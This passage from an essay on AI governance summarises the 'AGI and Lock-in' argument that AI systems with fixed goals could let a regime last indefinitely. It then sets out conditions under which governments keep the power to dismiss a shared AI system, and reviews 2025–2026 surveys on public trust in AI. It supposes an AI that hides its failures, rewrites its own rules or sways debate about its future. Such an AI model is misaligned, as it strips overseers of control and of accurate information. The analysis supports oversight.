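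Riedel worked out the mechanism in much more detail with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). A regime could store exact digital copies of its goals in many places and correct errors by comparing them. Written rules still need interpreting, and human interpreters gradually change their minds. The regime could avoid this by keeping an AI system that understood what the founders wanted and consulting an unaltered copy about each new case. Other AI systems could do the work of officials and soldiers, and the regime could regularly test them and replace any whose goals had changed. If most of the world's economic and military power backed the regime at the start, no outside enemy could overthrow it. The paper concludes that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

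Keeping several copies of a regime's goals is very effective against accidental damage. Suppose a regime keeps nine copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of damage in a year, and repairs them every year to match the majority. The chance that most would be damaged in the same year is about one in 80 million. Copies would not protect the regime from an insider who could change all nine at once.

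The paper describes what would be possible, and some of its conditions may never hold. Developers would need to give an AI system precise goals, which they cannot yet do reliably. Someone would also have to gain enough power to set up the regime, and want it to last forever. But rival states sharing a system would also want it to have fixed goals and resist tampering, since neither side would trust it otherwise. If they succeeded, the system would also be much harder to change.

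### Keeping the power to dismiss it

Leaders can dismiss an adviser with no other powers by ignoring it. This gets harder once the system controls weapons, or most of the information that reaches them. For governments to keep the power to dismiss it, several conditions would have to hold:

- People would need to be able to cut off its electricity and communications without its help, and they would need armed forces that still obeyed them.
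- Governments would need their own sources of information about its performance. If every intelligence report passed through the system, they might learn of its failures only if it reported them.
- They would need people who could take over its work. Sætra makes backup a condition of AI rule, and notes that the Covid-19 pandemic caused problems for many models trained on normal behaviour. A major war would be at least as abnormal.
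- The system could not be allowed to rewrite its own rules or choose its successor.
- It would have to stay out of the debate about its future. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) quotes a warning that bias in chatbots before an election could be especially hard to detect, because their conversations are private and personalised.

The voting rule would also matter. Suppose ten states share the system, it starts to fail, and each state independently has a 70 per cent chance of wanting to dismiss it. The chance of dismissal is only 3 per cent if all ten votes are needed, but 85 per cent if six are enough. A lower threshold would make dismissal easier still, but it would also make it easier for a few states to disable the system before starting a war.

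A fixed term might work better than a vote to dismiss the system, because its authority would end automatically unless enough governments renewed it. The governments would have to agree on all these rules before giving the system any power. Danaher warns that human review may be very difficult to introduce once opaque systems dominate.

### What people say

Surveys can show whether people would accept AI rule, but not whether it would be legitimate. If a majority approved a system that nobody could later dismiss, their grandchildren would have to live under it without having a say.

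The results depend a good deal on what people compare AI with, and it does well against politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* draws on about 4,000 participants in an international survey called Global Dialogues. In three rounds between March and August 2025, participants consistently said that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In the survey that CleanTechnica reports, almost 40 per cent of respondents said an AI system would weigh their interests more fairly than a person would in a decision affecting daily life, while about 31 per cent chose the person.

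Americans seem warier of AI when the question does not offer an alternative to it. The table combines a Proof Strategies survey, described in Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*, with polls from YouGov (2026) and Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do you trust AI searches to provide reliable information? (Government Technology) | 1,501 US adults, November 2025 | 37% yes; 31% trusted information from the US government |
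| How much do you trust AI to make unbiased decisions? (YouGov) | 1,099 US adult citizens, March–April 2026 | 32% a great deal or a fair amount; 56% not much or not at all |
| How much do you trust AI to make ethical decisions? (YouGov) | The same people | 23% a great deal or a fair amount; 64% not much or not at all |
| How concerned are you that AI will eventually take control of humans? (Fox News) | 1,004 US registered voters, February–March 2026 | 52% extremely or very; 47% not very or not at all |

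These answers are compatible with the ones about politicians. Someone who trusts AI a little and politicians even less would choose AI over them, but would still say they did not trust it much.

People may also trust AI more to inform them than to decide for them. The table is only weak evidence of this, because the question about information came from a different survey with different wording. The gap in trust between unbiased and ethical decisions is more reliable, since the same people answered both questions. YouGov explicitly separated informing from deciding in December 2025, when it asked 1,287 American adults how much they trusted AI to "go beyond providing information and make decisions". It concluded from the whole survey that greater exposure to AI had not led to greater trust.

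A Quinnipiac University (2026) poll about medicine comes closer to testing Sætra's box. It found that most Americans would want a person to help interpret medical scans even if AI had been shown to make fewer mistakes. If they feel the same way about war, even an excellent record might not persuade them to let AI make the final decision. In an October 2026 poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent also said AI was developing too fast.

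None of these questions is about a system shared with a rival state or a decision about war. An American who would let AI process a tax return might object strongly to an AI adviser that also served Beijing. A pollster could test this by randomly giving people one of four versions of a question. In each version, the AI would either advise the president or make the decision itself, and it would serve either the United States alone or both the United States and China. The answers would show whether people objected more to letting AI decide or to sharing it with a rival.
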